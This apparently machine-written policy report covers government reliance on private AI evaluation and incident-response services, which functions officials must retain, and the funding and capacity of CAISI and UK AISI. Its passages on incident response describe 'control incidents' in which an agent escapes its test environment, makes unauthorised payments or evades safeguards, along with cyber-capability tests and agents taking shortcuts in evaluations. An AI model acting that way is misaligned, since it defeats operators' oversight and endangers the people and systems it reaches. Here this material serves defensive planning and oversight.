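# Private AI evaluation and incident-response services for governments, and the state's own capacity

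## What governments need from AI evaluation and incident response, and who supplies it

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Incident response means preparing for, detecting, containing, investigating, recovering from and reporting harmful events. Governments need test results to judge, for example, whether a new model makes attacks on hospitals easier, and they need people who can find the cause and restore service when a network fails.

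Much of the skill needed for evaluation and incident response belongs to developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers also have the models, the computing power to run them at scale, and records of how customers use them. They now offer some of these resources to public bodies free, at a discount or under contract. Some governments that accept this help also regulate the developers, and more will do so from January 2027.

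### How a test works

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of a system's safety properties, capabilities and risks. The methods include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) and risk assessments for a single field.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a new model could break into a hospital network. Evaluators build a small copy of one, cut it off from the internet and leave a known security flaw in it. They hide a secret string of characters in a file on the innermost server. They connect the model to software that lets it type commands and read the results, which makes it an "agent", and instruct it to bring back the string within two hours. A script compares the agent's answer with the real string and records a pass or a fail.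 The evaluators repeat the run 20 times, because the same model can act differently each time. They also read the logs and throw out any run where the agent took a shortcut, such as using a password that someone had left in the test files.

Suppose the agent passes 7 of 20 runs, or 35%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on this task is about 18% to 57%. The ministry can conclude that this model, with these tools and this much time, can sometimes complete this type of attack without human help. That doesn't establish that attacks on real hospitals would succeed at the same rate, because real networks have people defending them and one task is weak evidence about others. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises evaluators to analyse their results with an explicit statistical model, which requires them to state how they get from the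 score to the conclusion.

A score of zero would be harder to interpret. The agent might have passed with better software or more time, or the developer's safeguards might have made the model refuse a task it could have done. Evaluators therefore often want a version without those safeguards. According to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give federal testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. A separate question is "uplift", which is how much a model adds to a person's own abilities. Evaluators usually measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. NIST is taking comments on draft guidance about uplift until 22 February 2027.

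Even a small test like this one depends on resources a ministry may not own. Adan and colleagues list computing power, access to the model, test data, scoring tools, and the funding and agreements that keep these available. They call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests over time. Taking part in a test does not guarantee any of this. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran the models itself.

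### How incident response works

Cybersecurity teams have for years followed a four-phase NIST cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review afterwards. Robert Saul, who manages the Customer Incident Response Team at Amazon Web Services, argued in a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026) that each phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent.

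In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary incident-response guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

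An organisation should prepare for an agent escaping its test environment and reaching an outside server by restricting the agent's network access, building a way to stop it quickly and drilling staff. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the later stages. Detection may rely on "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gained access it should not have. Staff then shut the agent down and preserve the model and its environment for investigators. Before restarting, they check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They then meet any legal reporting duties and, if they choose, share details with the federal testing office and the NSA.

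Reporting is narrower than information sharing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines a report as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

Who can respond depends heavily on what kind of event has happened, and three kinds are easy to confuse.

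An attack on a public system targets a government network or an AI tool that an agency runs. A federal exercise in June 2024, which SecurityWeek covered, dealt with threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems and the systems connected to them. Much of the evidence of such an attack is in the government's own logs or with the company that hosts the system.

An attacker may also use an AI model as a tool against the same network. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, gives the example of someone using AI to phish more effectively, tricking people into handing over passwords. The victim sees only the resulting emails or intrusions. If the attacker used a commercial service, the developer may hold the account records and the instructions the attacker typed.

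Sometimes the AI system itself causes the harm. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or safeguards. Their examples include making payments, contacting outsiders and controlling physical machinery without authorisation. They exclude actions that an attacker caused by planting hidden instructions in material the agent reads, because they treat those actions as instructed. Malfunctions also need a response, even when no agent has exceeded its limits. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers misuse, malfunction and unintended actions alongside attacks on AI systems.

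One event can belong to more than one of these groups. An agent that escapes a developer's test and breaks into a ministry's server has caused a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity incident for the ministry. The ministry can fix the vulnerability in its network, but it would probably need the developer's logs to learn why the agent broke in.

### The organisations involved

Besides developers, third-party evaluators also test AI systems. These are organisations that are neither the system's developer nor a government body, such as METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do.

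The US federal testing office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST presented the Commerce Secretary's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order later directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office had its present name by October 2026.

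CAISSI evaluates models for national security risks, especially in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit also includes acting as industry's main contact in government and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its position is unsettled. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

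The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body. Britain and Singapore led the 2025 exercise in which Kenya took part. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models and may evaluate those models itself. However, Adan and colleagues cite it as an example of a body that, in the international joint tests, ran tests others had designed.

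National cyber agencies, including CISA and the NSA in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain, handle the security side of incidents. US states are also starting to test AI. New York has launched a testing centre at Binghamton University, although Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that it can study only what companies disclose publicly.

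### Where the law binds developers

A developer is a regulated party when it must follow rules that the public body applies, advises on or supplies evidence for. Whether a developer meets this definition depends on the jurisdiction and, in several jurisdictions, on the date.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers.

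In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

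New York's RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Larger developers must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these heavier duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, together with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

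In May 2026 The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reported that the federal testing arrangements had no basis in statute, that companies could withdraw at any time and that CAISI could not block a release. NIST's description of the office under its present name still refers to voluntary agreements. As of 29 November 2026 no federal statute overrode state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. One of its sponsors now wants stricter state rules to survive.

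A developer that gives CAISI access to a model under a voluntary agreement may therefore also have to file a formal incident report with New York about the same model.

### What private suppliers provide

Private help to governments takes at least seven forms. The examples in the table differ in scale and purpose. Two of them, the discounted chatbot and the defence contract, are for general AI services that an agency might also use in testing or incident response.

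| Form of supply | Example |
|---|---|
| Developer-run tests reported to government | Large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, due to New York every quarter under the guidance that National Law Review describes |
| Access to models | Models with reduced safeguards, which developers lend to federal testers |
| Free or discounted tools and credits | OpenAI's August 2025 offer of ChatGPT Enterprise to US federal agencies at $1 per agency for a year |
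| Training and seconded staff | The June 2024 incident exercise, which brought more than 50 government and industry experts to a Microsoft site in Virginia, as SecurityWeek reported |
| Paid contracts | The US Defense Department's June 2025 agreement with OpenAI for AI prototypes, worth up to $200 million |
| Licensed or legally required private checkers | The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2027 |
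| Developer-led response | Amazon Web Services' Customer Incident Response Team |

These forms leave a government in quite different positions if the supplier withdraws. Staff keep what they learned in an exercise, but a testing programme that runs on a company's credits stops when the credits end. Adan and colleagues account for this by counting resources as the evaluator's own only if the evaluator controls them for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw them at will. They treat a provider's credits as partial control at best.

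Three questions matter most in deciding whether to accept such an offer. The first is whether the outside supply will leave the state with less capacity than it would otherwise have had, or fill a gap that the state would have left open. The second is what the supplier can do that the public body cannot do, or cannot do in time, and whether that is worth the dependence. The third is whether the supplier's other interests, including its interest in how the same government regulates it, could bias the work or give the supplier an unfair advantage.

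## Deciding what the state must be able to do itself

A government can make sure that a service exists without doing the work itself. In a 1961 article on city government, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren distinguished providing a service from producing it. A government provides a service when it decides that people will have it, sets the amount and standard, and arranges the money. Whoever does the work produces the service. If a city hires a company to collect rubbish, the city provides the collection and the company produces it.

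The same distinction applies to AI evaluation. A health ministry provides an evaluation when it decides that a model must be tested for its ability to attack hospitals, finds a tester and acts on the results. The tester produces the evaluation by building a copy of a hospital network and running the model in it as an agent. Outside producers are often quicker or cheaper, but that matters only for work the state is free to hand over.

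A government therefore needs to know whether it has a duty to do any of this work itself, or only to ensure that someone does it well. The arguments and laws below support a limited duty to do the work itself. Officials must make the decisions that bind other people and do enough technical work to judge what outsiders give them, but outsiders may do much of the rest.

### The arguments for a duty to produce

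The philosopher Chiara Cordelli gives an argument from legitimacy in *The Privatized State* (2020). Its main steps are roughly these:

1. No one may settle another person's rights and duties by private judgement alone.
2. Laws cannot settle every case in advance, so the people who carry them out must fill the gaps. In doing so they partly decide what others may do.
3. Such decisions are legitimate only if the person making them acts in the name of everyone, with proper authority and within an institution that serves public purposes.
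4. A private contractor does not meet this condition, because a contract does not turn a private organisation into a public one.
5. A state that hands this discretion to contractors therefore subjects people to a private will, even when the contractors decide well.

Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, two legal theorists, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in "The Case Against Privatization" (2013). They argue that for some acts, the identity of the person acting is part of the act. Punishment is their main example. A prison sentence expresses a community's condemnation only if someone who can speak for the community carries it out. Public officials can do so because they work within a practice in which politicians can direct and correct them throughout, whereas a contractor owes the state only what the contract specifies.

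The usual reply is that it does not matter who does the work as long as the results are good. David Osborne and Ted Gaebler's *Reinventing Government* (1992) popularised a version of this view, urging governments to focus more on setting policy and less on delivering services themselves. If a company's testers would find a dangerous capability that civil servants would miss, hospital patients have a strong interest in getting the company's test, and the civil servants' accountability to an elected government would do little to make up for the missed danger.

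This reply is convincing for measurement. If two teams run the same test properly, the agent's pass rate means the same thing whoever employs the testers. The reply is much less convincing for an order that a company stop running a model. Such an order deprives the company of the use of its property and may cut off a service that many people rely on. Those people can reasonably ask who had the right to give the order, even if it turns out well.

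Cordelli's fourth step is also open to challenge, because civil servants have private ambitions too and a contractor can accept close public direction. Perhaps the degree of public control matters more than who pays the salary. Even if so, the state needs officials who can exercise that control.

Paul Verkuil, a scholar of administrative law, makes the argument from accountability in *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007). In the United States, public officials take an oath and follow ethics rules, agencies disclose records and give reasons that courts can review, and both answer to Congress. Many of these duties do not automatically apply to a contractor doing the same work. When an agency leaves the substance of a decision to a contractor, the people who make the decision may escape the duties that should come with it.

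Jody Freeman, another administrative lawyer, replied in a 2003 article, "Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization", that a government can use contracts to impose public duties on companies that would not otherwise have them. A testing contract could require an evaluator to keep its logs for five years, open them to auditors and answer a legislature's questions. This can work only if someone in government can recognise a breach and is willing to act on it.

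In *Sharing Power* (1993), a study of US government contracting, the political scientist Donald Kettl argued that government must be a "smart buyer" that knows what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought. A buyer controls a supplier by accepting good work and rejecting bad work, so a buyer who cannot tell them apart has no control. AI evaluation is especially hard to judge from the final report, because a score of zero may reflect poor tools rather than the model's limits.

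A ministry that cannot assess an evaluator's work could pay a second evaluator to check it, as patients who cannot assess a surgeon's technique rely on licensing boards and second opinions. But someone in the ministry would still have to choose the second evaluator and decide what to do when the two disagree. There are also few evaluators to choose from. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, observed that a handful of companies had most of the money, staff and expertise for evaluating AI products.

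Zelikow and colleagues, who include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, do not think governments should try to match those companies. They see no prospect of public institutions doing so in the foreseeable future, and they suggest that repeating the companies' expensive tests may be a waste. But they insist that government institutes be able to rigorously assess the quality of the private work and reach their own judgement about it.

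Zelikow and colleagues ask more of governments when the danger is a hostile state building its own AI weapons. Companies lack the classified intelligence needed to study that threat, and the work is unlikely to be profitable, so they want governments to build at least a basic capability of their own. They still expect private companies to do most of the work alongside governments.

The same problem arises when a government uses an AI system itself. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that foreign ministries have limited means of scrutinising the systems they deploy and need internal capacity to do so. Delay makes this harder, because shared data pipelines and other connections can tie a ministry to its supplier. Ministries also have little published research to draw on. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of papers and identified only 12 on evaluating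 AI for foreign policy.

Under Kettl's argument, a government must be able to judge tests but need not run all of them. But people who have never run a test will struggle to spot a bad one. The practical argument therefore supports running some tests inside government, enough to keep staff competent.

### What US law reserves for officials

US federal law has the most detailed test for which work must stay inside government. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Congress later asked the White House budget office for a single definition for all agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014), the budget office kept the FAIR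 Act's wording and added two tests for applying it.

Under the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), a function is inherently governmental if it meets either of two tests.

The nature test covers functions that exercise the sovereign powers of the United States, such as arresting someone or representing the country in an intergovernmental body. Only officials may perform these functions, no matter how little discretion they involve.

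The discretion test covers choices that commit the government to one course of action when others are available. Contractors may exercise some discretion if existing policy sets the range of acceptable decisions and officials supervise the work and give final approval where necessary. Contractors may also give advice, develop options and choose technical methods, as long as an official can override them.

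An official's formal right to override the contractor is not enough. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy also rules out arrangements in which the contractor's role is so extensive, or its work so close to the finished product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. If a contractor chooses the health ministry's tests, runs them, scores them and drafts the conclusion, and nobody at the ministry can read the logs, then the contractor has made the decision, even though a minister signs the report.

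Two other categories apply to work that contractors may do. For functions "closely associated" with inherently governmental ones, such as drafting policy documents, agencies must consider using their own employees first and supervise any contractor more closely. "Critical" functions are those an agency needs to carry out its mission and keep control of its operations. The agency must have enough trained employees for these functions to understand its needs, develop alternatives and manage the work. If the contractor defaults, the agency must be able to continue with its own resources, another contractor or both.

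About 30,000 people sent a form letter asking the Office of Federal Procurement Policy to treat closely associated and critical functions as inherently governmental too. About 240 sent a different form letter warning that the policy would discourage useful contracting. The final policy kept the categories separate and stated that relying on contractors is not in itself a cause for concern. In 2012, the office issued a correction addressing the policy letter to all executive departments, not just the civilian ones named in the original.

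The rule that binds contracting staff is section 7.503 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The government is rewriting the whole regulation, and agencies have been adopting model text while the formal rulemaking proceeds. In the *FAR Overhaul* version, section 7.503 keeps the ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions and gives examples of work that does and does not count. Before an agency seeks bids, a responsible official must state in writing that none of the contracted work is inherently governmental.

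A proposed rule of June 2026, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), would move this policy from subpart 7.5 to subpart 37.3, with the other rules on service contracts. The council also proposed deleting subpart 37.5, on management oversight of service contracts, which it called generic and not required by statute. The ban on handing over decisions would remain, but the regulation would contain less about supervising the contractors who inform those decisions, which matters most under Kettl's argument.

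These rules leave two large gaps for AI evaluation. First, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy described its letter as covering companies that supply an agency under a federal procurement contract. A developer that tests a model for an agency free of charge, without such a contract, appears to fall outside it, even if it influences the agency's decision just as much. An agency accepting free help would have to choose to apply the test. Second, the letter gives no one a right to sue, so a citizen who thinks an agency has let a developer make its decisions cannot enforce the letter in court.

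### What human rights law requires

In April 1993, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby slum houses and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger in a report two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life.

The Court's reasoning applies to any activity, public or private, that may put lives at risk. States must have rules on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, including procedures for finding technical shortcomings and errors by the people responsible. The public has a right to information about the danger. If people die, the state must investigate independently and respond properly. Turkey also failed in this duty, since its courts gave two mayors suspended fines worth less than ten euros each.

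The judgment binds Turkey, and the Court applies the same principles to the other members of the Council of Europe, including Britain and every EU country. The Court leaves states a wide choice of means and does not demand an impossible or disproportionate effort, so a state could use private inspectors. It is debatable whether training or releasing an AI model is a dangerous activity in the Court's sense. The argument that it is would be stronger for a model that helps people attack hospitals than for one that writes bad letters.

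The Court found that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk. A government that receives an outside evaluator's report of a lethal capability, and has no one who can understand it, would therefore find it hard to plead ignorance.

Under Principle 5 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states should exercise adequate oversight when they contract with businesses, or legislate for them, to provide services that may affect human rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011, but they are not legally binding. According to the official commentary, states keep their human rights obligations when they privatise such services, and should make sure they can oversee the companies effectively, with independent monitoring.

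Principle 5 would clearly cover a company that tests software used to decide who receives disability benefits. It does not specify how many public employees the state needs or which tests they should run. Like *Öneryıldız*, it requires the state to make sure the work protects people but lets others do much of it.

### Applying the tests to nine tasks

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy advises agencies to divide a function into activities, because some may be inherently governmental and others not. The table does this for evaluation and incident response. The US lists do not mention AI, so each match in the table is an analogy. Governments elsewhere can use the same questions, but the US answers do not bind them.

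| Task | Nearest example in the US rules | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Determining the content and application of regulations | Officials; outsiders may analyse options |
| Choosing tests | Deciding which techniques to use and how often to test | Outsiders, for dangers that officials specify |
| Running tests | Providing inspection services | Outsiders, under close supervision |
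| Grading | Recommending a rating of another contractor's performance | Outsiders, under a scoring rule that officials approve |
| Interpreting results | Giving advice and recommendations | Outsiders may advise; officials must reach the conclusion |
| Deciding on release | Approving licensing actions and inspections | Officials, where the law gives them the power |
| Declaring an incident | No close match; the discretion test applies | Officials, when the declaration commits the government to act |
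| Ordering a shutdown | Significantly affecting the property of private persons | Officials; outsiders may carry out the order |
| Notifying the public | Giving out information about agency policies | Officials decide; outsiders may supply facts and drafts |

The US rules let contractors provide inspection services but reserve approving inspections for officials. That is a good model for AI evaluation, although some of the technical tasks involve policy choices.

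Choosing tests is the clearest case. Officials should decide whether to test for attacks on hospitals, help with biological weapons or both, because that choice determines which dangers the government can discover. They should then check that the tests cover the dangers they chose. A contractor can settle technical matters, such as whether to run an agent 20 times or 50.

The scoring rule determines how much judgment grading requires. A script can check whether the agent returned the right secret string, but when a biologist judges whether a model's answer would help someone grow a dangerous virus, the grade depends on what counts as help. Officials need to approve that standard and see the disputed cases.

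Interpreting test results requires still more judgment. If the agent succeeds in 35% of its attacks on the mock hospital, whether to warn every hospital depends on how many have the same flaw and how much harm an attack or a false alarm would do. Zelikow and colleagues argue that evaluators are the wrong people to weigh risks against benefits and should instead inform democratic government, which should decide.

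OpenAI takes a similar position on national security uses of AI in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which states that companies should help to inform the most consequential decisions, "not make them alone". The word "alone" leaves room for joint decisions. The US test is stricter, because it lets a contractor shape an inherently governmental decision only as an adviser whom officials can overrule.

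Release is different because the developer usually decides when to put a model on the market. The US federal testing office cannot block a release. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a provider that does not comply. Every public body also decides whether to let a model into its own systems, and it should not leave that decision to the company selling the model.

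Incidents are the hardest case because officials may not have time to review a contractor's advice. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy warns that time pressure can weaken an agency's control over a contractor. If officials cannot foresee the circumstances or specify acceptable conduct in advance, government employees may have to do the work themselves.

Advance instructions can solve part of this problem. A ministry could authorise a private response team to disconnect a server as soon as an agent starts copying patient records. The team would have to call the duty official within 15 minutes and could not reconnect the server without approval, which leaves it very little discretion. But an order for a developer to stop serving a model to all its customers affects many people who have no connection with the ministry. An official must give that order, and a law must allow it, because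 otherwise the government can only ask the developer to stop.

Declaring an incident can refer to two separate decisions. A developer must decide whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident it has to report, and it can do that without the government. A public body must decide whether the event calls for emergency measures, such as moving patients to other hospitals. The developer's view is useful evidence for the public body's decision but should not settle it.

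### The functions to retain

Retained functions are the tasks a public body must be able to perform itself even when it buys or accepts outside help. The arguments and legal tests support seven such functions for AI evaluation and incident response.

1. Set the thresholds and choose the dangers to test for. These choices determine how much risk the public will bear. Officials need enough technical knowledge to write a threshold that a test can measure.

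2. Judge the quality of a test. Someone on the public payroll must be able to read the logs, notice when an agent had poor tools or took a shortcut, and reject a report. Without this skill, the government's right to approve the work is a formality.

3. Run some tests without the supplier's staff. Repeating a sample of the supplier's tests checks its results and keeps officials in practice. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy likewise tells agencies to keep enough work in-house to build skills and preserve institutional knowledge. This is the function with the most room for compromise. A small country could share a testing team with an ally, provided that its own officials take part in the work.

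4. Reach a conclusion and give reasons for it. Officials should record what they concluded from the results and where they disagreed with the supplier. This answers Verkuil's concern, because a court or legislature can then question the people who decided.

5. Declare a public emergency, order a shutdown where the law allows and confirm that it has happened. This requires an official with the authority to act at any hour, and a way to check compliance that does not depend entirely on the developer's word.

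6. Decide what to tell the public, and when. The supplier may know the most about the event, but it may also have caused it. People who must protect themselves need an account from someone whose duty is to them.

7. Continue if the supplier leaves. The public body needs its own copies of test designs, results and incident records, and either staff who can use them or another supplier who can take over. It does not need to match the first supplier's speed or scale, but it must still be able to perform the other six functions.

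## Measuring the capacity a government already has

Before accepting outside help, a public body should find out what it can already do. Its budget is the easiest figure to look up, but it can mislead because it doesn't show whether the body can get access to unreleased models, or whether anyone in government is required to act on a serious danger it finds. An office with excellent staff may still lack both. The table lists five things to check and, for each, a sign that an outsider could look for.

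| Head | Question | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| People | Could the staff design a test, run it and recognise a bad one? | Technical staff in post, and tests they ran without a supplier's help |
| Access to models | Can staff test a model before its release, with its safeguards reduced? | A signed agreement or legal right, and the dates on which testing began |
| Computing and secure facilities | Can the office run a model on machines it controls and protect the model from theft? | A completed test on a copy of the model held in a government facility |
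| Authority to act on findings | Must anyone act on a finding, or at least answer it? | A law or order that names who must respond, and a decision that changed as a result |
| Freedom to publish | Can the office release an unwelcome result without asking permission? | A steady run of reports, including critical ones about domestic companies |

Most of these signs are things that have already happened, because a government can easily write a mandate it can't carry out. NIST lists six duties for CAISI, including working with the Defense and Energy Departments on evaluations, but only completed work can show how many of those duties the office can perform.

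### Money and people

Congress agreed to provide CAISI with up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's total budget for that year at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology. The loan was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

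A loan is worth less to the office than an appropriation of the same size. Since February 2024 the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and in May 2025 it began to favour full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). The two years the loan covered are also over, so unless some of the money is left, $10 million is the better figure for what CAISSI has now.

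The choice between these figures explains most of the disagreement over how far the United States trails Britain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the loan and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the ratio at about eight, without the loan. Six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so both ratios are probably based on the same British budget of $80–90 million a year.

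The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives a third ratio, about ten to one, using funding figures from mid-2025. It also lists £100 million (about $125 million) for UK AISI, but this is initial funding, not an annual budget, so dividing it by CAISI's yearly appropriation would exaggerate the gap. Relative to the size of the two governments, the gap is much wider than any of these ratios. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its budget that Britain devotes to its institute.

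Staff numbers are harder to determine. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2026, and CAISI is only part of that work. $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees at the Institute for Progress's estimate of about $350,000 each, if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contracts.

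Some other bodies look much larger, but their headcounts include people who do different work. In 2025 the European Commission said the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. The US Department of Homeland Security's September 2025 plan for a government shutdown listed 2,540 employees at CISA. Both figures are more than a year old. CISA's size also did not guarantee that it could examine a new threat. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, a model able to carry out large cyberattacks, the agency still had no access to it, according to the Institute for Progress. A ministry taking stock should therefore count only the people who could run or judge an AI test.

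The quality of CAISSI's staff is less in doubt than their number. Transformer describes them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Such people are hard to keep. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that qualified testers could easily earn more in industry. He wants an organisation that can recruit them for "tours of duty". Short postings can bring in skills that a government could not afford for a whole career, but an office that relies on them has to record its methods carefully, or it will lose some of its capacity each time a tester leaves.

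CAISSI has also struggled to keep a director. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and still held the post in November, according to the Associated Press.

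### Access to models

CAISI works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much this cooperation matters. Testers told models to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

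The testers ran the US models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. With access to only the public versions, the two institutes could have underestimated the US models and misjudged how far behind the Chinese one was.

The value of access also depends on how early it comes. An executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. With 30 days, an office that needs three weeks to build a test of hospital attacks would have at most nine days left to run it, repeat it and warn anyone.

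New York's testing centre has people and computing power, but its access is limited to what companies disclose publicly. Engadget reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, using Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing partnership.

The best public evidence for Britain comes from system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model and how it was tested. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its advanced models Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISSI. This is good evidence that the British institute gets useful access and finds problems the developers missed. It is weaker evidence against CAISSI, because developers decide what goes into a system card and CAISSI may have reported its findings privately.

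### Computing and secure facilities

Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so an office that holds them becomes a target for foreign intelligence services.

In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that testing would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. Security would be harder. The Federation proposes a facility disconnected from outside networks for the most sensitive work, with less sensitive tests running on the Energy Department's computers. It warns that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, so the government would have to start planning such a facility long before it needed one. Without one, the Federation concludes, the office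 could not safely hold developers' models and would have to test them on the developers' own machines.

The Kimi K3 report shows how hosting can limit a test. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and because of how it hosted the model, the two institutes could run only some of their usual cyber tests. They based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on one set of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for other models. In July UK AISI planned to put Kimi K3 through the same tests as other open models once the weights were public. When a model's weights are public, a government with its own computers can test it without the developer's help. It can't do this with the leading American models, because their developers don't release the weights.

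### Authority to act on findings

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a company to do anything, but UK AISI appears to have more influence over its own government than CAISI does. According to Transformer, UK AISI's findings feed into the work of regulators, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This influence depends partly on who holds which job, so a new prime minister could reduce it without changing the institute's budget or staff.

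CAISSI's part in two decisions in 2026 shows that skill can have little effect without authority. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which took them offline for a time. CAISSI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested one of the models days before the shutdown. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do.

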